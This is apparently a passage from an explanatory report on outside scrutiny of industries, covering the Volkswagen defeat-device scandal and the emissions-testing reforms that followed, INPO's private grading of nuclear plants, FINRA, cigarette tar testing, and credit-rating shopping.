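Since the FDA did not publish a running record of compliance, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre built one. Their software downloads the whole registry, uses each entry to work out whether the law covers the trial and when its results are due, and checks whether the sponsor has submitted any. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute publishes the findings on a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists every overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is late. The site also ranks sponsors and totals the fines that the government could have imposed. The institute was still updating it weekly in November 2026.

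Sponsors cannot easily dismiss the tracker's list by blaming errors in the registry, because the law makes them responsible for keeping their own entries accurate. The tracker does miss trials that were never registered. It also leaves out a trial when whether the law applies depends on one of the few details that ClinicalTrials.gov keeps confidential for commercial reasons.

Publicity alone has not made sponsors report results on time. The tracker was already running in 2018, when the on-time rate stopped rising. But others can use the information it makes public. TranspariMED plans to request the names of everyone the FDA emailed in March 2026, check which have since posted results, and publish the names of those who have not.

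GSK's unpublished Paxil trials came to light in 2004 only because of a state attorney general and a leaked memo. Now a doctor or journalist can look up which of a company's registered trials have overdue results, but they still can't see what those trials found.

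## What did the Volkswagen scandal change in emissions testing?

Before 2015, regulators in Europe and the United States measured a new car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, using a second-by-second speed schedule that carmakers knew in advance. After the Volkswagen scandal, Europe added a test on public roads and required its authorities to check cars already in use. American regulators already re-tested cars, but they added tests that they don't describe in advance. New European diesels now emit far less on the road. However, carmakers won a looser limit for the first few years, and courts still disagree about which software is illegal.

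### A test that a car could recognise

The European laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle, lasted 20 minutes and covered 11 km at an average of 34 km/h, according to the European Court of Auditors' 2019 review, *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal*. The car's wheels turned on rollers at a controlled temperature and humidity while a driver followed a set speed schedule and instruments sampled the exhaust. The American test used a different schedule but worked in the same way. Fixed conditions let regulators compare cars fairly, but they also make a test easy to recognise.

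The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when fuel burns at high temperature and pressure and damage people's health. *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft & Ors* (2020), a High Court judgment in an English lawsuit by about 91,000 Volkswagen drivers, describes a valve that lowers NOx by sending some of the exhaust back into the engine. This produces more soot, which collects in a filter, and the engine has to burn extra fuel to clear it. Other diesels store NOx in a trap or neutralise it with urea, which the owner has to top up. Running these systems at full strength all the time therefore uses more fuel, requires more upkeep or reduces performance.

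Volkswagen's defeat device avoided most of that cost by running the emissions controls fully only in the laboratory. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016, *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations*). In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers, nobody steers, and the speed follows the official schedule. When the readings fitted a test, the engine's computer used settings that kept NOx within the limit. Otherwise, it used settings that favoured other aspects of performance.

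Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesels used a timer. They ran cleanly from the start of the official test until about when it would end, and then the software changed the settings.

Carmakers could also improve their laboratory results without a defeat device. Some adjusted the brakes or disconnected the alternator to reduce the load on the engine. This was often legal, like tuning a car's belts and airbags to one crash test, but it made official figures less useful. Between 2001 and 2016, average carbon dioxide emissions from new European cars fell by almost 31 percent in the laboratory but by only 9 percent on the road.

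### Three cars on Californian roads

Researchers at West Virginia University found the Volkswagen problem with equipment small enough to carry in a car. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, had hired them to measure diesel cars on American roads. The award was only about $69,000, after the university had proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

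Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three cars on five Californian routes that included highways, city streets and mountain roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Two of the cars also went through the official test in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's clean air regulator. The American limit was 43.5 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre.

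| Car | NOx control | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap | 22 mg/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea | 16 mg/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea | Not tested | At or below the limit, except in the hills (about 10 times) |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The researchers had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. The engines were already warm on the road, which should have lowered their NOx emissions, since a cold start usually produces more. Car B was also driven nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State and averaged six times the limit. Results from Car C, which came from another maker, suggest that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving.

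Thompson and colleagues did not name the cars' makers or accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

California's Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to explain the results. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars in the United States for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem. The Board tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road and found that their emissions were still too high. It then varied the laboratory test to look for the cause, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results.

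The two agencies finally told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it gave them an adequate explanation. Without approval, the company could not sell those cars in the United States. It admitted the defeat device in early September 2015, and the EPA issued its notice on 18 September. The California Air Resources Board's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covers about 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the limit, and it credits the university and the ICCT with raising the first questions. Volkswagen soon acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had similar software, including more than 8 million in Europe.

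Sixteen months passed between the university's report and the notice. The researchers, like the crash testers, needed only a car and the right equipment to show something was wrong, but they could not see the software or make Volkswagen explain it. The company resisted the evidence for more than a year and gave in when it stood to lose a year's diesel sales in the United States.

### Similar laws, different regulators

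European officials had known for years that cars emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The European Commission's own research centre reported this in 2011. ICCT (2014) collected measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 km. Third parties had supplied the European data, and all but one of them belonged to the working group designing the EU's on-road test, so the people negotiating the reform had good evidence of the problem before the scandal broke.

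European law also banned defeat devices, in almost the same words as American law. Both define one as something that senses how the car is running and makes the pollution controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect. Both allow exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage.

Muncrief and colleagues find that the important differences between the US and the EU were in enforcement. Applicants in the US have to list every device that changes how the pollution controls work, say what each one senses, and explain why it isn't a defeat device. At the time, the EPA could seek up to $37,500 for each illegal vehicle, or about $18 billion for 482,000 cars. The EU had no comparable disclosure procedure and left penalties to each country.

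A carmaker needed approval from only one national authority to sell a model throughout the EU. The European Parliament's inquiry into the scandal found that carmakers chose which company would test their cars, and that most tests took place in the carmakers' own laboratories. A carmaker could try a new model many times before calling in the tester for the final run. The authorities and the testers did only the legal minimum of checks, and both earned a significant part of their income from the fees. An authority that became much stricter than the others risked losing business to them.

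American carmakers also run the approval tests themselves, without even an outside witness. The EPA then repeats about 15 percent of the tests, choosing some at random and others because they look risky. The ICCT's *The future of vehicle emissions testing and compliance* identifies this independent re-testing, backed by the power to enforce the rules, rather than the laboratory test itself, as the fundamental difference between the two systems.

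Even so, the American system approved Volkswagen's cars for seven model years. Repeating the official test would trigger the defeat device again, so independent testers need to be able to change the test to expose it.

Volkswagen exploited the vagueness of European law. Its representatives told a committee of British MPs that the law did not require carmakers to declare software or forbid a car from recognising a test. They also argued that the valve returning exhaust to the engine was not part of the emission control system. This valve was the main NOx control on most European diesels of that generation, so the argument would have exempted it from the ban on defeat devices. The High Court rejected Volkswagen's reading of the law in 2020, and the company settled with the English claimants for £193 million in 2022.

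### Tests that makers cannot rehearse

The quickest reform came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A week after accusing Volkswagen, it wrote to all carmakers that it was adding checks to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The EPA could now drive a car in any way an ordinary owner might, and it did not tell carmakers which driving patterns it would use. The change needed no new law or pollution limit because the ban on defeat devices already covered normal driving.

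The new checks led to a second discovery within six weeks. On 2 November 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting the timer software to its 3.0-litre diesels. The company at first denied that this was a defeat device, but admitted that it had not declared the software properly. On 19 November it told the EPA that the problem affected all its 3.0-litre models from 2009 to 2016, according to the EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015). That added about 85,000 American cars to the total affected.

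American regulators could also reject a manufacturer's proposed repairs. In January 2016, California turned down Volkswagen's first plan for fixing its 2-liter diesels, according to the EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* (2016).

### On-road tests and checks in Europe

Europe's main reform was the Real Driving Emissions test, in which a driver takes the car through towns, along country roads and onto a motorway with instruments attached to the exhaust. The scandal sped up work on the test, which a working group had started in 2011, choosing portable equipment in October 2012. Average NOx has to stay below the limit over both the whole trip and the urban part. Traffic, weather and hills vary between trips, so there is no fixed driving pattern for software to recognise.

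The rules still set boundaries for a valid trip, which exclude, for example, temperatures below minus 7°C and aggressive driving. The European Court of Auditors warns that makers could design cars to be clean within those boundaries and leave emissions high outside them. Regulators can guard against this by testing some cars outside the boundaries, as the EPA does.

Since May 2016, carmakers have also had to declare the main settings of their pollution controls and any others that take over in particular conditions. An undeclared setting is itself a breach, so a regulator who finds one does not have to work out what the engineers intended.

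A second reform replaced the old laboratory cycle with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure, which lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 km at an average of 46.5 km/h, and takes account of a car's optional equipment. It became compulsory for all new cars in September 2018. It is mainly meant to give more realistic figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide. It would not have stopped Volkswagen on its own, because the test still follows a published schedule.

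The EU also required more checks on cars already in use. National authorities must now re-test some of the models they have approved, using three to ten cars of each. The Commission expected the authorities in France, Spain and Luxembourg to check about five models a year. Separate national bodies must inspect one vehicle for every 40,000 registered each year, and a fifth of those inspections must cover exhaust emissions. For the Netherlands, with about 455,000 registrations in 2016, that means only three exhaust tests a year.

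The Commission's research centre planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, while the EPA tested an average of 40 a year between 2009 and 2013. The centre's tests probably do more to deter cheating than the national minimum, because a carmaker can't avoid them by choosing a lenient country.

Since September 2020 the Commission has also been able to suspend or withdraw an approval, order a recall and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. It can fine a maker only if no national authority has already done so. Fines must be proportionate and large enough to deter, but the law gives little guidance on the amount. A country that wanted to protect its own carmaker might therefore impose a small fine first.

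Environmental groups and other recognised outsiders can now test cars as part of enforcement, which gives researchers like those in West Virginia a formal role. The portable equipment alone costs about €80,000, which may keep many of them out. Roadside sensors are cheaper and less accurate, but can usually identify the most polluting cars for a proper test.

### How strict should the road test be?

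Carmakers had the most success weakening the limit for the on-road test. The laboratory limit for a new diesel was 80 mg of NOx per kilometre. For the road test, the EU multiplied this by a "conformity factor". With a factor of 2.1, a car could emit 168 mg/km and still pass.

| Conformity factor | Road limit for diesels | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 128 mg/km | Never: the Commission's initial proposal |
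| 2.1 | 168 mg/km | All new cars from September 2019 |
| 1.43 | 114.4 mg/km | All new cars from January 2021 |
| 1.1 | 88 mg/km | All new cars from September 2024 |

National governments agreed on a factor of 2.1 in October 2015, less than six weeks after the EPA's notice. They planned to lower it to 1.5 later, and the Commission eventually changed that figure to 1.43. The carmakers' association had argued that companies needed time to redesign their engines, and it warned that even the looser limits would force many diesel models off the market early. In February 2016, a motion in the European Parliament to veto the deal failed by 323 votes to 317.

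The carmakers' best argument for a looser limit in road tests was that portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. If an instrument can read up to 43 percent too high, a car that emits 80 mg/km could measure 114.4 mg/km and fail because of the instrument's error. Multiplying the limit by 1.43 prevents this.

However, an instrument can also read too low, so an allowance for error lets some dirty cars pass. By the EU's own later estimate, measurement error also accounts for only 34 mg/km of the extra 88 mg/km that the first factor allowed carmakers. The other 54 mg/km was in effect a temporary concession while they improved their cars. The allowance for measurement error has since shrunk as the instruments and the procedure have improved.

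Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the 2.1 factor in court, arguing that Parliament and the national governments had set the 80 mg limit in law and that the Commission had no power to loosen it through a technical regulation. The EU's General Court agreed in December 2018. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment because it found that the regulation did not affect the cities directly enough for them to sue. It did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. By then the 168 mg limit no longer applied to new cars.

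Carmakers, which for years had wanted low laboratory figures, also found an advantage in high ones under the new test. The EU planned to set its carbon dioxide targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point, so a high figure in 2021 would make the later targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission looked at 114 newly approved vehicles and found that makers had declared carbon dioxide values about 4.5 percent higher, on average, than the measured ones, with the largest gap at 15 percent. The Commission responded by basing the starting point on measured values.

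Exhaust limits for cars have hardly changed since the scandal. The next set of European standards, Euro 7, became law in 2024 and applies to new car models from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. The European Commission had proposed lowering the diesel NOx limit to 60 mg/km, but after opposition from carmakers and several governments, the limit stayed at 80. Euro 7 does require cars to meet their limits for longer and to monitor their own emissions in use.

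### Did diesels get cleaner?

Earlier limits had reduced diesel emissions on the road much less than intended. Diesels approved under the Euro 5 standard emitted about 800 mg of NOx per kilometre on the road, against a limit of 180. Under Euro 6, before on-road testing was introduced, the average was about 450, against a limit of 80. Emissions had fallen, but they had risen from about four times the limit to more than five times. The problem extended beyond Volkswagen. When eight European countries re-tested diesels after the scandal, almost all the cars exceeded the limit on the road, some by a factor of more than ten.

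By November 2018, 463 diesel models from 28 brands had passed the road test at 168 mg/km or less, ten months before every new car had to. That is at least 63 percent below the earlier average of 450 mg/km. The comparison is rough, because the older figure is an estimate for driving in general and the newer one is a limit for trips within set boundaries. But that difference cannot easily explain such a large fall, and the auditors report that makers fitted more effective equipment, such as urea systems, without which they could not have passed.

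The road test was therefore much more effective than the tighter laboratory limit that preceded it. Carmakers already knew how to build the emissions-control equipment, and some were selling it in America.

Cars already on the road improved much less. Volkswagen recalled more than 8 million cars in the EU, and other makers recalled about 3 million, mostly to update software. Motoring clubs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland tested nine recalled cars on a laboratory motorway cycle and found that NOx emissions had fallen by 25 percent on average. New hardware could cut them by 60 to 95 percent but cost more. In the United States, Volkswagen had to take most of its diesels off the market or modify them, and the EPA checked that the modifications worked.

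Misleading test results also affected decisions outside the car industry. Several European cities use a car's Euro standard to decide whether it may enter the centre, but the standard is a poor guide to what older diesels emit on the road.

### Who paid

By July 2026 Volkswagen had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mainly in the United States, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. It paid US authorities a $2.8 billion criminal fine and a $1.45 billion civil penalty. It also agreed to put $2.9 billion into a fund for reducing NOx and $2 billion into electric vehicle charging and promotion.

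Europe had many more of the cars but imposed much smaller penalties. German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion and its subsidiary Audi €800 million for failures of supervision. Italy's competition authority fined the group €5 million, and the Dutch consumer authority fined it €450,000, the most that Dutch law allowed. By early 2019 no EU country had penalised any carmaker for breaking the type approval rules themselves. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

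### What still counts as a defeat device?

Much of the remaining litigation is about software that weakens the pollution controls in some ordinary conditions, such as cold weather, whether or not it can detect a test. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Volkswagen software was a defeat device because it kept exhaust recirculation fully on only between 15 and 33°C, and much European driving happens in colder weather than that.

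An English judge took a narrower view on 10 July 2026, in a case that about 1.6 million people had brought against various carmakers. The High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), explains that a defeat device must sense test conditions and be intended to make the emissions controls work better during the test. The claimants had to show more than that the controls worked less well on the road. Both sides agreed that the cars, built between 2012 and 2017, did not have to meet the laboratory limit in ordinary driving. Europe's on-road test now limits new cars' emissions in ordinary driving too.

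The trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën, and the judge rejected most of the allegations. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm representing claimants, counts three vehicles with illegal devices, one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that Mercedes had removed its device in a December 2015 update, and that the judge found the device had not made the pollution controls less effective.

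Under a broader reading of the definition, the judge would have found illegal devices in cars from all five makers. Most of the individual allegations would still have failed, partly because the claimants could not prove how much each device had increased emissions. Analysing the software was usually not enough without emissions tests, and even the tests were hard to interpret. Regulators who rely on a ban alone face the same difficulty, whereas a road test lets them fail a car that emits too much without proving why.

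The ruling will also apply to about 800,000 similar claims against other carmakers. In October 2026, the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal, but their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal for it, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). A further trial on compensation was due to start that month. Mercedes has told a London court that it owes its customers nothing because they have not lost any money, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*. Extra NOx also harms people who never bought one of the cars, but they are not claiming compensation.

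## Can an industry set up a body to rate itself?

Some industries set up and pay for their own inspectors, and this can work. American utilities have graded one another's nuclear plants since the 1980s, and a private body polices the country's stockbrokers. In both cases a government regulator backs the private inspectors, and a company that refuses to cooperate can lose its business. But neither group of inspectors gives the public a ranking. Cigarette makers and companies selling bonds did offer ratings to the public, and those ratings turned out to be badly misleading.

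### Hostages of each other

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for stricter government rules and told the industry to set and police its own standards as well. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that inspects their plants.

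Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history based on interviews with well over a hundred people, says that each nuclear utility had until then behaved like an "island unto itself". After the accident, Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", meaning that one company's accident could ruin them all.

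*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains why this threat is credible. A country can make electricity in other ways, so it can close all its nuclear plants after a bad accident. Several European countries decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Devanney, a severe critic of the federal regulator, points out in the blog post *Why is INPO far more effective* that American liability law also tied the utilities together financially by making them, in effect, insurers of each other.

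### Inspections and grades

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the process at that time, when INPO covered 66 sites belonging to 26 utilities. A team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing and reviewing its report. It also watched the plant's operators respond to simulated emergencies.

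The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, checks whether plants obey the law. INPO judges them against the industry's best practice, so its grades show differences among plants that all meet the minimum standard. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), in 1983 it gave chief executives a set of indicators for each plant, including an overall judgement of performance that later became a number from 1 to 5.

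| Grade | What it means | Share of sites, about 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | About 40% |
| 2 | Strong leadership and very reliable equipment | 40 to 50% |
| 3 or 4 | Often low standards, weak daily operations or broad equipment problems | 10 to 15% |
| 5 | Safety margin substantially reduced; the plant shuts down | None since the late 1980s |

Each year, INPO's president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and tells them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the grade on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. A former nuclear chief at one utility compared that recognition to winning an Academy Award.

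These meetings keep the attention of people who can spend money on a problem. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at the two reactors of his company's Cook nuclear plant but knew less about two units at the coal-fired Conesville plant.

INPO keeps the grades from the public because its inspectors depend on what a plant's staff tell them. In an account of its work that the NRC published in 2026, INPO argues that staff will speak frankly only if they trust it to use the information privately and constructively. Members must not pass its reports to outsiders or use them for competitive advantage. When one plant's mistake holds a lesson for others, INPO circulates the lesson without naming the plant.

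### The insurer and the regulator

A poor grade also makes insurance more expensive. The utilities insure their plants against damage and lost output through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. INPO shares its grades with this insurer, which charges less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably put its cover at risk. None had left by the time of the oil spill commission's report. INPO can also suspend a member, but said in 2007 that it had never needed to.

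INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and wrote more letters. These concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

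INPO had found the problems years earlier, but the executives kept their jobs until the NRC closed the plant. The NRC in turn uses operating data that INPO collects. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

Nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical American plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen by a factor of seven.

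These are INPO's own figures, and they do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC regulated the same plants throughout, and owners earn more when their plants run more of the time. Taylor and Wolak nevertheless consider INPO a major cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants too leniently and that its industry funding may compromise it. In 2002, more than twenty years after INPO was founded, serious damage was found in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant. INPO blamed this partly on a poor attitude to safety at the plant, which its inspectors now look for.

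### Brokers who must join

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American stockbroking firms, inspects the firms and punishes those that break the rules, but it does not grade them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed FINRA as the model for an AI standards body (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

FINRA is a private corporation with no government funding. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that Congress requires firms that trade securities to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, so they have no real choice about joining. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises FINRA. To limit the industry's influence, FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, according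 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). Some people still worry that the public members' own interests could shift over time.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. In March 2022 a FINRA panel expelled Alpine Securities and ordered it to pay restitution after finding that it had charged unreasonable fees and misappropriated clients' assets, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Continued Challenges to FINRA Authority*. Alpine appealed to another body within FINRA. In early 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of violating an order to stop its unlawful conduct and began a faster procedure to expel it. Alpine then sued, arguing that a private organisation could not lawfully hold such power.

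The SEC can review most of FINRA's penalties, but an expulsion under the faster procedure took effect at once, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Issues Long-Awaited Decision in Alpine v. FINRA*. A firm could therefore be out of business before the SEC had looked at its case. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine without SEC review, but did not stop the disciplinary case itself. The court wrote that federal law turns expulsion into "a flat legal prohibition on trading securities at all", as quoted in the National Law Review. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

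FINRA's strongest power therefore comes from Congress, and the courts may let FINRA use it only if a government agency can review the decision first. The Alpine case shows how severe the penalties are, but not how much misconduct they prevent.

### The smoking machine

In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, told cigarette makers they could state how much tar and nicotine their brands produced if they used one standard test and made no health claims. In the test, a machine smoked each cigarette down to a set length, taking one 35-millilitre puff a minute, each lasting two seconds (FTC notice, Federal Register, 2008).

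This made brands comparable, and most health officials then believed that less tar meant less lung cancer. But companies could lower their figures without making smoking any safer. The National Cancer Institute lists several methods, including filters, paper that burned faster, and tiny holes around the filter that mixed air into each puff. The machine left the holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers, sometimes without knowing it.

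If air from the holes made up half of each puff, the machine would draw in 17.5 millilitres of smoke at a time. A smoker who covered the holes and took a 50-millilitre puff would inhale almost three times as much. Smokers of low-tar brands tended to take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs because they wanted their usual amount of nicotine.

The holes worked because the test left out the smoker's behaviour. Unlike a Volkswagen with a defeat device, the cigarette could not detect that it was being tested. By 2008 federal health agencies agreed that the figures were not useful for judging how much tar and nicotine a smoker would get, or for comparing brands.

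The test was very hard to change. In 1994 the FTC and Congressman Henry Waxman asked the National Cancer Institute to hold an expert conference on it. The FTC proposed a revised test in 1997. Cigarette companies defended the old one, and public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. In 2001 that review found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

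The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008. All four major American manufacturers objected, and Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby" in which each company would choose its own way of measuring. That concern was reasonable, but a standard method doesn't help buyers if its results are wrong.

### Grades that the seller buys

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors use it, but the *issuer*, the company selling the debt, usually pays a rating agency to produce it. An agency that gives low grades may lose customers to a more generous rival. Europe's vehicle approval authorities had a similar incentive to be lenient.

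Even if every agency is honest, an issuer can gain by shopping around. Suppose three agencies each have a 20 percent chance of mistakenly giving a weak bond the top grade, and their mistakes are independent. If the issuer can see all three grades and publish only the best, much as a drug company might publish only its favorable trials, its chance of getting a top grade is 49 percent (1 − 0.8³).

Before the financial crisis of 2008, rating agencies gave top grades to many securities built from risky home loans, and had to downgrade them when borrowers stopped paying. Taylor and Wolak list Citibank, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the firms that had invested heavily in them. The Council on Foreign Relations article says that public trust in the ratings suffered because issuers paid for them. The crisis alone can't show how much of the error came from this arrangement, because the agencies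 also badly underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time. But an agency that depended on issuers for its income had little reason to look for such a mistake.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Four differences stand out.

| | INPO | FINRA | Cigarette test | Credit ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one member's failure threaten the rest? | Yes | Somewhat | No, low figures helped every maker | Somewhat |
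| Is there a regulator in reserve? | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC supervises FINRA | The FTC could punish false claims, but had approved the test | Regulators did little to check the grades |
| Can the body exclude a company? | Yes, which would endanger its insurance | Yes, which bars it from trading | No | No, an issuer can try another agency |
| Does a bad result put the body's income at risk? | No, dues depend on the number of sites and reactors | Hardly, since firms cannot join a rival | There was no rating body to pay | Yes, the issuer may go elsewhere |

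Four cases cannot show which of these conditions are essential. FINRA's example suggests that a shared threat is not essential if the law makes membership compulsory. Investors will still need brokers after a scandal, and Taylor and Wolak argue that the financial industry lacks the nuclear industry's incentive to restrain reckless members. The cigarette test failed because it measured the wrong thing. Better funding or a power to expel companies would not have solved that unless someone could also change the test over the makers' objections.

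The case for a regulator in reserve is stronger, because *Changing Business as Usual* gives two examples of what can happen without one. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices. Electric utilities, the industry that founded INPO, opposed government rules on coal ash and offered a voluntary plan for managing it, and federal regulators held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

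A power to exclude members can matter even if nobody uses it. The American Chemistry Council can expel companies that ignore the chemical industry's safety programme, Responsible Care, but later research found that pressure from other executives did more to make members comply. INPO works in much the same way. The chief executives of its member companies do not want to explain a rating of 4 to their peers, and they know the consequences of losing their membership.

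A rating can still be sound when industry pays for it. The nuclear industry funds INPO, and carmakers can pay Euro NCAP to test their models. The danger arises when a company can choose its grader or stop paying after a bad result. A rating body should also be separate from the industry's lobbyists. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, and the oil spill commission thought the American Petroleum Institute was unfit to run a similar body for oil because it had long opposed safety rules.

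INPO had another advantage that would be hard to copy. When utilities founded it, they competed much less than most companies do, and regulators limited what they could earn by taking risks. Their plants used a small number of well-known designs. The official then in charge of regulating offshore drilling warned that oil companies might be less willing to let inspectors from rival firms see their technology. The commission added that oil companies would want assurance that working together on safety would not break competition law.

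### What secrecy buys

INPO's grades are sometimes a stronger incentive than a public score would be. Households cannot choose which reactor their electricity comes from, so a bad plant would lose few customers if its score were public. The people who hear the grades can lend staff to a struggling plant, and the insurer can charge it more.

But INPO's grades are secret, so they are not a precedent for a public ranking. Utilities agreed to let their competitors' staff look for faults on the understanding that the findings would stay private, and they might have refused if INPO had planned to publish them. INPO argues that plant staff would say less if the grades were public. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and secrecy also benefits utilities with bad grades.

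A body that relies on a company's staff to point out problems may have to publish less in return. Crash testers never faced this choice because they could buy the cars. Such a body does not have to keep everything secret, since INPO gives the NRC operating data and shares anonymous lessons with other plants. But people who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out from INPO whether the plant is rated 1 or 4.

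## Which pressures overcame resistance, and under what conditions do ratings work?

No single pressure explains why companies came to accept outside scrutiny. The table compares the earlier cases and one more, a 1983 US rule that required chemical companies to tell the people who work with their products about the hazards.

| Case | Who held power over the firms | What opened the way | What the firms got in return | How firms gamed it |
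|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-test ratings | Car buyers, whom testers could inform without the makers' consent | A 1972 law in the United States; the first published results in Europe in 1997 | Good results to advertise | Some strengthened only the side of the car that testers crashed |
| Trial registration | Journal editors, then Congress | The 2004 lawsuit over Paxil | Access to leading journals; later, one federal law | Vague entries and switched outcomes |
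| Emissions tests | Regulators who could refuse approval | Volkswagen's exposure in 2015 | A looser road limit for the first few years | Some declared high carbon dioxide figures, which would have eased later targets |
| Nuclear inspections | The federal regulator, a shared insurer and other chief executives | The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 | Secret grades, and cheaper insurance for good ones | No clear example, though critics allege leniency |
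| Stockbrokers' regulator | Congress, which made membership compulsory | A federal law | Seats on the board of a private regulator | Firms get no grade to game |
| Cigarette tar figures | The Federal Trade Commission | Its approval of one standard test in 1966 | Low figures to advertise | Air holes that smokers covered |
| Credit ratings | Investors, although issuers paid the agencies | No single event | Grades that helped to sell debt | Issuers could shop for the best grade |
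| Chemical hazard labels | State legislatures, then the federal workplace regulator | State and local laws from 1977 | One federal rule, weaker than the first proposal | Many data sheets were incomplete, perhaps through carelessness |

The cigarette figures and the credit ratings failed because they misled the people who relied on them. The other six systems succeeded in a limited sense, since companies came to tolerate them and they did some good. Cigarette makers and bond issuers also needed the least persuading. Companies readily accept a rating that makes nearly all of them look good, so their support is poor evidence that the rating works.

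### Six explanations

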